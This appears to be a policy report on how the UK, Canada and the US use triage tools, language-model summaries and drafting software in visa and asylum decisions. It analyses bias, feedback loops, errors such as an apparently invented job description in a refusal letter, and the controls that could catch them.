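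Neal's inspectors agreed with the route in 96 of 100 sampled files and concluded that the system appeared to comply with equality law. They also found 41 risk profiles that sent applications to the complex stream, covering 21 nationalities. None used nationality alone, but some came close. One covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre. The Home Office justified it by pointing out that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after receiving a visa.

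Many profiles used location, which can stand in for ethnicity or religion. Some were long overdue for review. Five of the ten equality assessments that inspectors sampled cited Wikipedia for their statistics.

Staff had also been sorting applications informally, outside the tool. One office kept a shared notebook of what inspectors considered unofficial risk profiles. Another required officers to refer all first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, which had no basis in the official table of checks. Allocation staff in one office ignored non-complex ratings from certain application centres. In its reply to Neal, the Home Office (2023) said it had already carried out four of his five recommendations, one of which was to stop such practices.

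The current design still allows some feedback. A nationality can join the list because of how many of its nationals claim asylum in Britain, or because of its refusal rate under rules that deal mainly with deception. Unlike asylum claims, deception refusals depend on how closely officers read visa applications, because officers who run more document checks on a nationality will find more of its forgeries. The checks are useful, and Croydon's enrichment team, which carries them out, found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week. But that count doesn't include forgeries missed in the stream with fewer checks.

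Daily targets widen the difference in scrutiny. Neal reported that junior officers had to decide 40 to 50 applications a day and senior officers 25. Files that junior officers referred upward did not count towards their target, so they lost time when they acted on doubts.

The route also affected how long people waited, although they all paid the same standard fee. Among 6,280 applications that arrived on 1 November 2022, officers decided 92% of non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of complex ones and 30% of files that junior officers had escalated. In its equality assessments, the Home Office had predicted minimal effects on service.

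### Canada's rule against automated refusals

Canada began using machine learning to triage online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018. In January 2022 it added a model for all other countries, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the immigration minister from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). Analysts draw rules from these models, and the rules do not adjust themselves in use.

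For some routine files, the tool also approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer must still decide whether the person is admissible, which covers matters such as criminality and security. Files that do not receive automatic approval go to an officer for a full assessment. IRCC does not allow any tool to refuse an application or recommend refusal, and it bars the use of generative AI to support decisions on applications. Chinook, a separate program that displays application data for officers, does not use AI.

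In Canada, a triage tool therefore can't directly cause a refusal. According to a government answer on openparliament.ca, officers are trained not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a recommendation to refuse. The department also argues that automating easy cases leaves officers more time for difficult ones. If all this is true, the sorting does not disadvantage applicants in the slower queue.

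The effect of automatic approvals on wrongful refusals depends on how officers treat the applications that remain. Suppose two groups each contain 900 eligible and 100 ineligible applicants, and officers wrongly refuse 5% of the eligible people they assess. Without a tool, each group has 45 wrongful refusals. Suppose a tool then approves 600 eligible applicants in group A but only 300 in group B, because group A's files look more like past approvals. If the officers' error rate stays at 5%, they wrongly refuse 15 of the remaining 300 eligible people in group A and 30 of the remaining 600 in group B.

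Both groups are better off than before, which supports the Canadian claim. However, eligible people in group B are now twice as likely to be wrongly refused as those in group A, even though the tool has refused no one. If the tool approved no ineligible applicants, 18% of the people left for officers are ineligible, compared with 10% before. An officer who notices that the files are weaker may become more suspicious of all of them. If the rate of wrong refusals in the queue rises above 7.5%, group B will have more wrong refusals than it did without the tool.

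Automatic approval can therefore harm the applicants it does not approve without breaking any Canadian rule. Training may prevent this, but checking would require measuring wrong refusals among comparable applicants before and after the tool is introduced. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study in which automated triage shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal, and immigration lawyers describe similar experiences. These accounts are a reason to investigate, but a high refusal rate in the slower queue does not prove that the tool causes wrong refusals, since harder cases belong there.

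Canada also uses triage to select applications for extra verification. Since 2023 IRCC has used the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which applies machine learning to find risk patterns in cases where officers have confirmed misuse, such as fraudulent documents. The department uses these patterns to choose which new applications to verify. It does not pass the tool's output directly to the officers who decide those applications, which is a sensible safeguard against confirmation bias. However, the confirmed fraud in the cases the tool analyses still depends on where officers looked for it.

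### Tests of language models as immigration officers

A language model could also triage applications using material that fixed rules ignore, such as a cover letter or interview notes. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, 10,000 pairs of invented applicants to the United States. Each model had to act as an immigration officer and choose the applicant with the better case for admission. The profiles varied at random in nine attributes, including nationality, occupation, level of English and previous trips. Mao and Zhao compared the results with a 2015 experiment in which members of the American public made the same kind of choice.

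Because the attributes varied at random, a statistical model could estimate how much weight each one carried. It gives every attribute a coefficient, β. If two applicants differ only in that attribute, the chance of choosing the one who has it is 1 / (1 + e^−β), so a coefficient of zero means an even choice. Applying this formula to the published coefficients gives the following chances:

| Choice between otherwise identical applicants | Public | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo |
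|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi chosen over Indian | 35% | 48% | 59% |
| German chosen over Indian | 55% | 61% | 57% |
| Polish chosen over Indian | 53% | 58% | 58% |
| Interpreter user chosen over fluent English speaker | 30% | 12% | 12% |

Mao and Zhao conclude that nationality was not a major factor because the coefficients for most countries were not statistically significant. That reason holds for GPT-3.5, where three of the nine countries differed significantly from India, the reference country, but not for GPT-4 Turbo, where five did. The effects were small compared with those of a job offer or an earlier unauthorised entry, but a small effect can decide a close case.

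The penalty for using an interpreter was far larger than any nationality effect, and both models applied it more heavily than the public did. Language is closely related to nationality. An authority that deleted the nationality field but kept a note about the interpreter would remove only the smaller effect.

Mao and Zhao also asked the models about their preferences. The answers favoured Germany and France over Poland and suggested that people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional security checks. But in the paired choices, GPT-4 Turbo favoured Iraqi and Sudanese applicants over otherwise identical Indians. Testing a model's choices is therefore a better way to check for bias than asking the model whether it is biased.

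These results are weak evidence of the size or direction of bias in current models. GPT-4 Turbo dates from April 2024, and far more capable systems have replaced it. The task was also artificial, because the models picked the better of two people, while a visa officer applies legal criteria to one. The method is still relevant, as is the finding that two models from one company had different nationality patterns. An authority that changes the model behind a tool can't assume that an earlier bias test still applies.

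*Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) tested language models as advisers, for example on academic careers. It compared the scores that models gave the same university or city when asked in different languages, and found evidence of nationality bias. The study did not involve immigration decisions, but visa files arrive in many languages, so a bias test in English alone would be incomplete.

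### Controls for a triage tool

The most direct way to detect a feedback loop is to send a random share of low-risk files to intensive review. In the example with equally honest groups, officers would refuse 18% of the group A files in this sample, the same as in group B. The authority would then know that the gap between 4.9% and 18% came from how the files were reviewed, not from the applicants.

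Random allocation can also show that a group does carry more risk. If 15% of group B were ineligible, officers would refuse 22% of its applicants and 18% of group A's sample under intensive review. The true difference would be four percentage points, rather than the 17 suggested by the ordinary statistics. The authority can learn this without sending high-risk files to light review, which should answer most security objections. In Britain the change would be simple, because senior officers may already decide files from either stream.

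In the example, the sample leads to about eight more wrong refusals of eligible people for every 100 eligible and ineligible files it moves from light to intensive review. A second officer should therefore check each refusal in the sample before it goes out, and the authority should make sure these applicants wait no longer than others. How many files the sample needs depends on the audit.

Officers in both streams should decide without seeing the rating. Otherwise the random sample also fails, because an officer who sees "non-complex" on a file may review it less closely. Several senior officers told Neal that they ignored the rating, but in 19 of the 100 files he sampled, officers had noted that they took it into account. Staff said this was standard wording. The Home Office defended the note as an audit trail, but a log that only managers can open would serve that purpose equally well.

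British managers had a better argument for disclosure, which was that officers who do not know about a risk may miss it. An authority can meet this concern by giving the officer a specific task instead of a general warning. An instruction such as "Confirm this bank statement with the bank" helps an officer find a forgery, while a "high risk" label gives them nothing to verify and may affect how they read the whole file. Reserving complex files for senior officers weakens the control, since an officer whose queue contains only complex files knows how the tool rated them. Mixing some non-complex files into that queue, without labels, would solve this and also supply the random sample.

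Removing nationality from the inputs is not enough, because other inputs can stand in for it. The British criteria of 2020 did not mention nationality, but one was whether the trip cost less than a tenth of the applicant's yearly income, which is much easier to meet for someone from a rich country. Testers can change the nationality in a file, leave everything else the same and see whether the rating changes. They should then repeat the test with birthplace, application centre, travel history and language. For a language model, they should also vary names and writing style, and run every file several times because the model's answers can differ between runs.

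An input can be proper even if it affects groups differently. For example, past compliance with a visa is relevant to whether someone will leave on time, even though people from some countries have had fewer chances to show it. The authority should have to show that such an input predicts the answer to the legal question among applicants who received the same level of review.

Finally, the authority should compare outcomes by stream and nationality, including waiting times, refusals, decisions that a second officer would reverse, and what visa holders later did. Under the British manual, offices should check whether a random sample of at least 10% of people who received visas complied with their conditions. These checks provide good evidence of wrong grants because they cover both streams. They omit eligible people whom officers refused, so the authority also needs a second review of a random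 sample of refusals. Both samples should include files that staff sorted using notebooks, spreadsheets or local custom, since Neal found some of the least defensible rules there.

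## Summarising interviews and searching country information

Unlike triage, which affects how closely an officer reads a file, summary and search tools affect what the officer reads. The best-documented examples are the Home Office's two asylum tools, which cover the interview and the country information, the main evidence in most claims.

### What each tool takes in and produces

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool, in full use since April 2026, turns the typed transcript of a claimant's main interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary. It is meant to help users get to know a case quickly or return to one they have already seen.

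A summary of an asylum interview is safer when the officer reading it also conducted the interview, because they may notice if it contradicts what they heard. An officer who never met the claimant has no memory to check it against. In a borders inspectorate survey reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), 73% of officers said they always or often used an arrangement in which the same person interviews the claimant and decides the claim.

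The transcript may also be incomplete. Inspectors found interviews in which officers had asked claimants to keep their answers short or had not explored important facts. About 18% of interviews completed between October 2024 and June 2025 needed a follow-up, so some claims have two transcripts. A summary of only one could leave out an answer that clears up a problem in the other.

The Asylum Policy Search tool, in full use since July 2025, lets officers use a chat window to ask questions such as whether gay men face violence in a particular country. It finds relevant passages in the Home Office's country policy notes and the department's replies to earlier requests for country information, then writes an answer. It does not cover expert reports or other country evidence that a claimant's lawyer may submit. Officers use the tool before the interview and when they write the decision.

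Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, again says both tools use GPT-4o through a Microsoft service. But the group's January paper named GPT-4, and *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) says no published government document identifies the model. The Home Office began its pilot in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o, so it may have tested an older model than the one officers now use.

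The Home Office has also refused to publish the summarising tool's prompt (the written instructions given to the model), citing cyber security and the risk of abuse. Without it, outsiders cannot judge whether the model is instructed to include the facts that the legal test requires.

### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office evaluation of April 2025 compared officers who had a tool with officers who did not. Each tool had its own pilot, in two asylum offices.

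| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Officers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Users with doubts | 23% not fully confident in the summaries | 5% not confident in the tool's accuracy |
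| Effect on decision quality | None detected | None detected |

Technical specialists checked every summary before officers saw it. They removed 9% for inaccuracies or missing information, and officers handled those cases in the usual way. Of the officers who answered the survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount of information.

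The search tool saved officers about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when writing the decision. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and just over half wanted to keep using it.

The two confidence figures come from very few people. The 23% is six of 26 officers, and the 5% is two of 39. The survey after the second phase of the summary pilot drew only six replies, so the evaluation left them out. Officers also logged their own times, and the Home Office chose the offices because they were available, not because they were typical.

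The specialists' screening is a more serious limitation, because the results for time, confidence and decision quality all come from summaries they had already checked, while in normal use nearly all summaries reach officers unchecked. At the pilot's error rate, about one summary in 11 would be flawed, and Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports a higher failure rate in checks after the rollout.

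The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout. In April 2026, an MP asked about error rates, and a minister repeated the 9% and 23% figures from 2024 in a reply on Parallel Parliament. The summarising tool went live a week later.

### What "no effect on quality" means

To compare decisions, the Home Office reviewed a sample from each group using Calibre, its system for recording quality checks. The scoring rules that Tuckett reproduces count minor, significant and fail errors, and a decision can score badly even if its outcome was probably correct. The legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group is therefore probably mistaken when it criticises the comparison for appearing to measure only whether similar proportions of cases reached the same outcome.

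A better criticism is that the pilot was too small. About half of asylum decisions met the quality standard in the year to March 2025. The evaluation does not give the size of the reviewed sample, but even if the Home Office had reviewed all 429 cases in the summary pilot, that baseline implies a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way on the difference between the groups, so the pilot could easily have missed a drop in satisfactory decisions from 51% to 45%. For the search pilot, the margin would be about nine points by the same calculation.

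The scores are also unreliable. For the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's figure was 62%. Nobody could reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers check technical specialists' quality assurance work, and in the year that included the pilots, only 28% of those checks on decisions produced a satisfactory score.

A small drop in quality would matter financially as well as to claimants. Saving 23 minutes on each of a thousand summaries frees about 383 hours, worth roughly £15,000 if an officer's hour costs £40 (an assumed figure). The opinion cites a report in *The Times* that an asylum appeal costs about £4,000. Four extra appeals per thousand claims would therefore cancel the saving, and the pilot could not have detected a change that small.

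Officers' later experience of the tools was mixed. In the inspectorate's survey, which closed in August 2025, about 52% of the 138 officers who gave an opinion agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. Forty per cent agreed that the tools had made them more productive, and 28% disagreed. The questions covered every AI tool an officer had used, including unapproved ones, and only six officers had used the summarising tool. The results therefore mostly concern policy search, whose effectiveness and reliability Tuckett describes as "varied".

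### Where the 23 minutes came from

According to the evaluation, officers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. If that percentage is a share of the original time, a review took about 72 minutes without a summary (23 ÷ 0.32) and about 49 minutes with one.

The day after the rollout, a minister said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that officers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Illingworth argues that this conflicts with the time saving, which came from spending less time reviewing the transcript. The Open Rights Group opinion similarly argues that it is hard to see how officers would save time if they had to check each summary against the full record.

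The two claims can be reconciled in principle. For a 50-page transcript, 72 minutes is about 86 seconds a page and 49 minutes is about 59 seconds. An officer could read every page in 49 minutes and save time by rereading fewer of them. This fits the department's answer that a summary only orients the reader. Officers in the pilot similarly described it as a refresher that showed them the basis of the applicant's claim.

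It is just as possible that some officers skimmed or skipped pages. The evaluation reports total time, not which pages officers opened or for how long, so we cannot tell whether they read carefully and reread less, or read only part of the material. The officers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but they could not have known about a fact that both the summary and their own reading missed.

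Workload makes officers more likely to read only part of a transcript. In the inspectorate's survey, 84% of officers said that senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025. If they raise them again to reflect the 23 minutes saved, officers who want to read the whole transcript will no longer have time.

In October 2026 a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help officers navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The pilot version's summaries did this poorly because they gave no references to the transcript, and some officers said they saved little time as a result. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

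There is no sign yet of faster decisions across the asylum system. The Electronic Immigration Network reports Open Rights Group's calculation that the average monthly number of initial decisions after April 2026 was 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. The tools did not necessarily slow officers down, because staffing and the mix of waiting claims also affect these figures. But the time saved in the pilot is not evidence of a shorter wait for claimants.

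### Three legal arguments about the quality of decisions

The Open Rights Group opinion, published in March 2026, argues from general public law that the tools could make asylum decisions unlawful. One of its arguments concerns the department's choice to adopt the tools, and two concern individual decisions.

**Adequate enquiries.** A public authority must take reasonable steps to find out what it needs to know before it makes a decision. Lawyers call this the *Tameside* duty, after a 1976 case about schools in Tameside. The opinion argues that the duty is especially demanding here because a wrong refusal can expose someone to persecution. It argues that the Home Office had to measure how often each tool is inaccurate, test the effect on decisions, assess the risk of bias and consider alternatives before adopting the tools, and had to keep monitoring them afterwards.

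The Home Office can reply that it ran pilots with comparison groups and that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists approved the method. Courts usually let the authority decide how far to enquire, unless its choice was unreasonable. The reply is weaker for the search tool, because the evaluation reported users' confidence but no error rate. It is also weaker if the department ignored its own recommendation to fix known limitations first. The opinion found no public information on whether the department had fixed them.

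**Relevant evidence.** In *Karanakaran* (2000), the Court of Appeal confirmed the duty to consider every material fact. The opinion argues that this duty belongs to the human officer. If the summary omits a material fact and the officer doesn't read it elsewhere, the officer has not considered it, even if the model processed it. The decision may be unlawful even if every sentence in the summary is true.

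A decision can also be unlawful if it depends on an error of fact. The Court of Appeal held in *E v Home Secretary* (2004) that the true fact must be objectively verifiable, the claimant must not be responsible for the mistake, and the mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning. A false statement in a summary could easily meet these conditions, because the transcript would prove it wrong. An omission might also qualify, because the court included mistakes about whether evidence on a point was available.

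The opinion concedes that "no issue would arise" from the duty to consider relevant evidence if an officer uses the summaries as an aid but properly considers the whole source record. It also accepts that officers do not appear to be letting the tools make their decisions. The argument about relevant evidence therefore depends on what officers read, and a claimant who has never seen the summary has little chance of proving what the officer read.

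A log of whether officers opened the transcript could settle much of this, especially if it also recorded which parts they opened, which version of the summary they saw and when they wrote the decision. It would show if an officer had never opened the transcript, though it would not prove that they had thought about each page. It would also protect officers who read everything.

### Why omissions are harder to catch than inventions

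Suppose a two-page summary makes 40 statements about a 50-page transcript. An officer can find invented statements by checking those 40, but to find an omission the officer must read all 50 pages and notice what is missing, because nothing in the summary shows where to look.

The Open Rights Group opinion draws on published research to list several ways in which models lose or distort information:

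- They may give too little weight to the middle of a long text, which in an interview may be where the claimant describes the persecution.
- They may choose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous phrase.
- They may miss what a speaker implies. A claimant might say, "After they took my brother, I slept at my aunt's." A summary that says only that the claimant moved to an aunt's house has lost the reason for the move.
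- They may be less accurate about cultures that appear rarely in English-language texts.

Most of the summarisation studies it cites date from 2024, and newer models may do better on all of these points. But the Home Office tools reportedly use a model from that year.

Some omissions also make a truthful account look inconsistent, as in the example of the missing arrest date. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, claimants must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that they have a characteristic such as a religion or political opinion that could lead to persecution, and that they fear such persecution, so an omission of this kind can defeat a claim before the officer considers how dangerous the country is.

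Search answers can omit exceptions. A country note might say that the police generally protect people from family violence, but that women without male relatives often cannot get help. If an officer asks only whether the police offer protection, an answer based on the general statement would be accurate but badly misleading when the claimant is one of these women. According to the evaluation, officers must open the full country note, where they should find the exception if they read far enough.

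### Controls for summaries and searches

**Links to the source.** Every sentence in a summary should link to the answer in the transcript that supports it, and the officer should be able to see the original wording beside it. Where a recording exists, the link should also give the time in the audio, because the transcript can contain mistakes. A language model can produce a wrong link as easily as a wrong sentence, so separate software should confirm that each linked passage exists. The search tool already gives references, contrary to the assumption in the opinion. It should also display the passages it used and the date of each country note.

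These links help officers catch invented details in the summary but do not reveal omissions. To help with those, the software can also highlight the answers that the summary does not link to. If a transcript has 200 numbered answers and the summary links to 130 of them, the officer would read the other 70 in full. This still saves some time, but it would miss a detail dropped from an answer that the summary covers only in part, so it cannot replace reading the transcript before a refusal.

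**Checks before use.** Having specialists check every summary, as the pilot did, would take a lot of staff time at full scale. If a specialist needed 49 minutes to compare a summary with its transcript, that would be more than twice the 23 minutes the officer saved. Software can do part of the work on every file, for example by listing names, dates and places that are in the transcript but not the summary. People can then concentrate on cases where omissions are most likely or most harmful, such as long interviews, claims involving torture, and claims with more than one transcript.

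Before adopting a summarisation tool, an authority should measure how many relevant facts the tool omits. Specialists can take past interview transcripts, list the facts that matter to the legal test, and count how many are missing from the tool's summaries. The authority should report both the share of facts omitted and the share of summaries that omit at least one. If 50 transcripts contain 1,000 such facts and the summaries omit 40, the tool has kept 96% of them. But if each missing fact comes from a different case, 40 of the 50 summaries are defective. The authority should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

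A test must also allow a tool to fail for leaving things out. Illingworth reports that the Home Office's form for checking live summaries includes a score for whether important facts are missing, but a low score there cannot make a summary fail. An authority that uses such a form could approve a summary that is accurate but omits the reason the claimant fled.

The search tool needs a similar test, using questions that country specialists can already answer in full, including the exceptions. The Home Office logs every question officers ask, according to Parallel Parliament, so it could build the test from real queries. As of April 2026, it had trained officers to use the tool but had no standard operating procedure for it. A short procedure could require officers to read the relevant section of the country note before relying on an answer, and to search again using the claimant's circumstances.

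**Correction by the claimant.** The claimant is the person most likely to notice that something is missing from the summary. British claimants can already obtain and correct the interview transcript, but they do not see the summary. An authority could send the summary with the transcript and allow a fixed period for corrections. It could do this whether or not claimants have a legal right to be told about the tool, as the opinion argues they do. Claimants would be unlikely to use this to improve their stories, because a correction would only have to point to an answer already in the transcript.

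Many claimants would need a translation or a lawyer's help to use this control, and some would not know which facts matter legally. A period for corrections could also delay a decision, though it need not if it runs while the claim is already waiting for an officer. A claimant's silence should not count as agreement that the summary is complete.

The Open Rights Group opinion suggests that the tool index the transcript instead of summarising it. The tool would mark which paragraphs mention, for instance, torture or a political party, and the officer would then read the claimant's own words. An index can still miss a passage, and it may save officers less time. But it gives them no summary to rely on in place of the transcript, so it fits much better with the Home Office's claim that the tools only help officers find information in the record.

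## Drafting refusal letters and decision notes

In late February 2026, Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. She was a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University. According to *When AI gets it wrong*, a Canadian lawyer's newspaper column (Powell, 2026), the refusal letter described her job as wiring control circuits, building robot panels and troubleshooting. The officer refused her because those duties did not match the work experience she claimed. She had never done such work or claimed to.

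The applicant receives a refusal letter, unlike an interview summary. Adé could tell immediately that the description was wrong, but by then the application had been refused.

### Facts and inferences in the Adé case

The Toronto Star broke the story in March because of a disclaimer at the bottom of the letter. In it, the department said that generative AI had supported the processing of the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that AI had not made or recommended the decision. A Slashdot post by haroldbasset, *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, quotes the Star as believing this was the department's first such disclosure in a refusal.

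Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian's permanent residence application* (2026) reports that the department told the Star a human officer had made the decision and generative AI had played no role in it. It also reports that the department reopened the file after Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, asked for reconsideration. The headline wrongly calls Adé Nigerian, but the text says she is from France.

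Nobody seems to dispute the false duties, the disclaimer or the reopening, but the claim that a language model invented the duties is a reasonable inference. Vukelic said the tool had "hallucinated" them, the usual word for a model's inventions, but he also said he would love to see what the officer saw.

Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration website that worked from the Star's article, describes a different error. Canada gives each occupation a code with a list of typical duties, and in this account the department referred to a code that Adé had not used. The wrong code could have brought an electrical worker's duties into the letter without anything being made up. A person or a program could have made that mistake. A page from another applicant's file could also have produced the same letter.

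False statements in a decision are weak evidence that a machine wrote it. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports on *Horvath*, a November 2026 ruling on a Canadian refugee case in which a tribunal member had quoted a Federal Court judgment that does not exist. Language models are known to make this kind of error, but the refugee's lawyer does not believe AI was involved and blames carelessness with a large volume of case law. The tribunal directs its members not to write decisions with AI.

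The officer's check failed, wherever the false job duties attributed to Adé came from. Anyone who compared the letter with her application should have noticed that it listed building robot panels among the duties of an immunologist.

### Whether an internal tool resolves the contradiction

In a briefing note for its minister the same month as the refusal, IRCC ruled out using generative AI tools "such as ChatGPT" to support decisions on applications. It also disclosed in the note that it used generative AI to create summaries and had just launched IRCC Assistant (Beta), an internal chatbot for writing, editing, summarising and analysis. IRCC describes the chatbot as safe for handling information.

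A secure internal assistant resolves part of the contradiction because it addresses one objection to public chatbots, which is privacy. By late 2024 the department had told staff not to enter personal information into public chatbots, according to openparliament.ca. The ban on using generative AI to support decisions would still apply to an internal assistant, unless the department reads "such as ChatGPT" to mean public tools only.

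The department could also distinguish between processing an application and deciding it. Its AI strategy already counts producing documents as an administrative task outside decision-making. This distinction holds if the officer refused Adé for other reasons and the tool only wrote the letter, although the letter then misstated those reasons. But if the officer relied on a generated description of her work, the tool influenced the decision itself, because the mismatch in duties was the ground for refusal.

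The published accounts do not identify the tool used on her file, so it is unclear which of these happened. After the Star's report, the department again said that officers may not use generative AI when deciding applications, according to New Canadian Media.

In the strategy, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada also promised to label AI output with the specific system that produced it and to validate the output rigorously against reliable sources. The disclaimer, as reported, does not name a system. If a model generated the duties, the department also broke its promise to validate AI output.

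### Chinook and standard refusal wording

Canadian immigration officers had software to help them write refusals long before they had language models. In March 2018 the immigration department began using Chinook, a tool that officers and technical staff had built in Microsoft Excel because the official case system was slow. It handled applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. In 2021 the public learned how Chinook worked when the government filed an affidavit in *Ocran*, a Ghanaian student's challenge to the refusal of her study permit. *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (Balakrishnan, 2021) describes the affidavit and the cross-examination of Andie Daponte, the official who gave it.

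Chinook copied details such as age, citizenship and purpose of visit into a spreadsheet that displayed many applications together. Assistants could add short summaries of an applicant's finances or travel history. Daponte said the deciding officer had to review everything, but Chinook did not track whether the officer went back to the full files.

When an officer decided to refuse, a window called the "notes generator" opened. The officer chose grounds from a multiple-choice list, and Chinook suggested standard wording for them, which the officer could edit or ignore. The department told staff to delete the spreadsheets daily for privacy reasons. Officers copied their reasons and any risk indicators into the official system, but not the column of working notes. In *Mehrara*, a 2024 case, the Federal Court cautioned that systematic deletion of such material may not be best practice.

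Daponte said Chinook let the department process up to 35% more applications. The refusal rate for study permits rose from 34% in 2018 to 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020. Ocran's lawyer blamed Chinook for the rise. When asked whether it was the cause, Daponte did not answer, on legal advice. The figures alone are not enough to establish that it was, especially for 2020, when the pandemic reduced applications.

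The court dismissed Ocran's challenge in February 2022. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, describes the case as the department's attempt to win judicial approval for Chinook and writes that the approval "never came". The department noted that the court had found the officer's reasons reasonable, but conceded that Ocran had not directly challenged the tool (IRCC, *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making*, 2022).

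The department says Chinook is not AI because it only displays stored information, contains no decision-making algorithm and fills in template wording for grounds that an officer has selected. This description is fair, since people wrote the templates in advance and the notes generator could not have produced an invented career in electrical work. The department nevertheless began an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of Chinook after a parliamentary committee made recommendations about the tool (IRCC, *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making*, 2024).

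Standard wording can be false about a particular person. In *Shaikh*, an officer refused a study permit partly on the ground that the applicant had no significant family ties outside Canada. The applicant lived in Karachi with his parents and younger brother, and the Federal Court found the officer's sentence unintelligible.

The most useful ruling for anyone designing a drafting tool is the Federal Court's *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), which concerned Farshid Safarian, an Iranian industrial engineer who wanted to study for an MBA. The officer's notes consisted largely of boilerplate that appeared to come from Chinook. Boilerplate that is reasonable in one case may be unreasonable in another. Justice Sébastien Grammond held that using it is not objectionable in itself, but that the court must be satisfied that the officer considered the facts of the case and must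 be able to understand the conclusion.

Besides the boilerplate, the officer gave three specific reasons for the refusal. Safarian's earlier studies were in another field, he had held the same job for seven years, and his employer's letter promised a promotion without mentioning a raise. Grammond called these reasons "devoid of logic", since people often take an MBA after studying something else and working for some years. He quashed the refusal and sent the case to a different officer.

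At the hearing, the government's lawyer offered a better reason, which was that the degree might not change Safarian's job because the duties in the employer's letter closely matched his current ones. Grammond refused to consider this reason because it was not in the officer's notes.

### StateChat

There is less evidence on drafting in the United States. StateChat's best-documented drafting use is for diplomatic cables, and none of the accounts described earlier connects it with visa refusals. American refusal notices also require little drafting, since they may do little more than cite the statute.

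A consular officer could use a general chatbot to tidy case notes. IRCC Assistant is also a general tool, and staff can use it for any writing their work requires. Rules on drafting should therefore cover general-purpose assistants as well as software that an authority buys for casework.

### Whether the officer decides before seeing a draft

The model may read the file and write a refusal for the officer to edit and sign, or it may put into words a conclusion the officer has already reached. The finished letters may look identical, but the reasons originate with the model in the first case and with the officer in the second.

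Refusing an application becomes easier when a language model drafts the refusal letter first. Refusals have generally taken officers more writing than grants, which usually need little explanation. That writing is useful because an officer who struggles to put the reasons into words may realise that the evidence does not support them. An officer given a ready-made refusal loses that chance to reconsider.

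A draft can also contain grounds that the officer never thought of. In *Safarian*, the judge could see that the government's lawyer was adding a reason after the decision. When a model adds a reason to a draft and the officer signs the draft, neither the applicant nor a judge can tell that the reason didn't come from the officer.

It is safer for the officer to decide before the software drafts the reasons, but this is not enough. Chinook's notes generator opened only after an officer had decided to refuse, and the court still received notes that contained little about the applicant. The officer had to select a ground for refusal but did not have to record the facts behind it. Deciding first also does not prevent errors if the officer relied on a faulty summary.

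### A safer order of work

The following procedure combines an early decision with a record of the facts:

1. The officer reads the source record and writes each finding as a short line with a page reference, including findings in the applicant's favour. A reference to a machine-made summary does not count.
2. The officer chooses the outcome and marks the findings that support it. The software saves this entry with the time, before any draft exists.
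3. The model receives the findings, the outcome and the relevant legal provision, and turns them into prose. It does not receive the rest of the file, which leaves it less material for building new grounds.
4. Software checks each factual statement in the draft against the findings and the cited pages. It also checks that any judgment quoted in the draft exists, and lists findings that the draft has left out. The officer cannot sign while a statement remains unmatched.
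5. The officer reads the letter beside the cited pages and signs it. An officer who thinks of a new reason returns to the first step instead of adding it to the letter.

Ordinary software can compare names, dates, amounts and job titles. Checking whether a paraphrase is faithful may require a second language model, which can also make mistakes, so its output should not replace the officer's reading. The authority should keep the findings, the first draft and the signed letter, whereas the Chinook spreadsheets were not kept.

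This order may also help with classification in the EU, because the case for exemption is stronger for a tool that only puts the officer's own findings into words than for one that generates new grounds.

The procedure checks facts but not reasoning. The officer's three concerns about Safarian could all have passed it with accurate page references, and the refusal would still have been illogical.

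In Adé's case, the step that would have caught the error depends on how the false duties got into the letter.

| Possible source of the false duties | What would have caught them |
|---|---|
| The model added them while writing the letter | Step 4, because no finding or page supports them |
| The model put them in an earlier summary | Step 1, because the officer would have no page to cite |
| A person or program used the wrong occupation code | Step 4, if the software compares the code with the application form |
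| Her file contained another applicant's document | Possibly nothing, unless the software also checks the name on each document |

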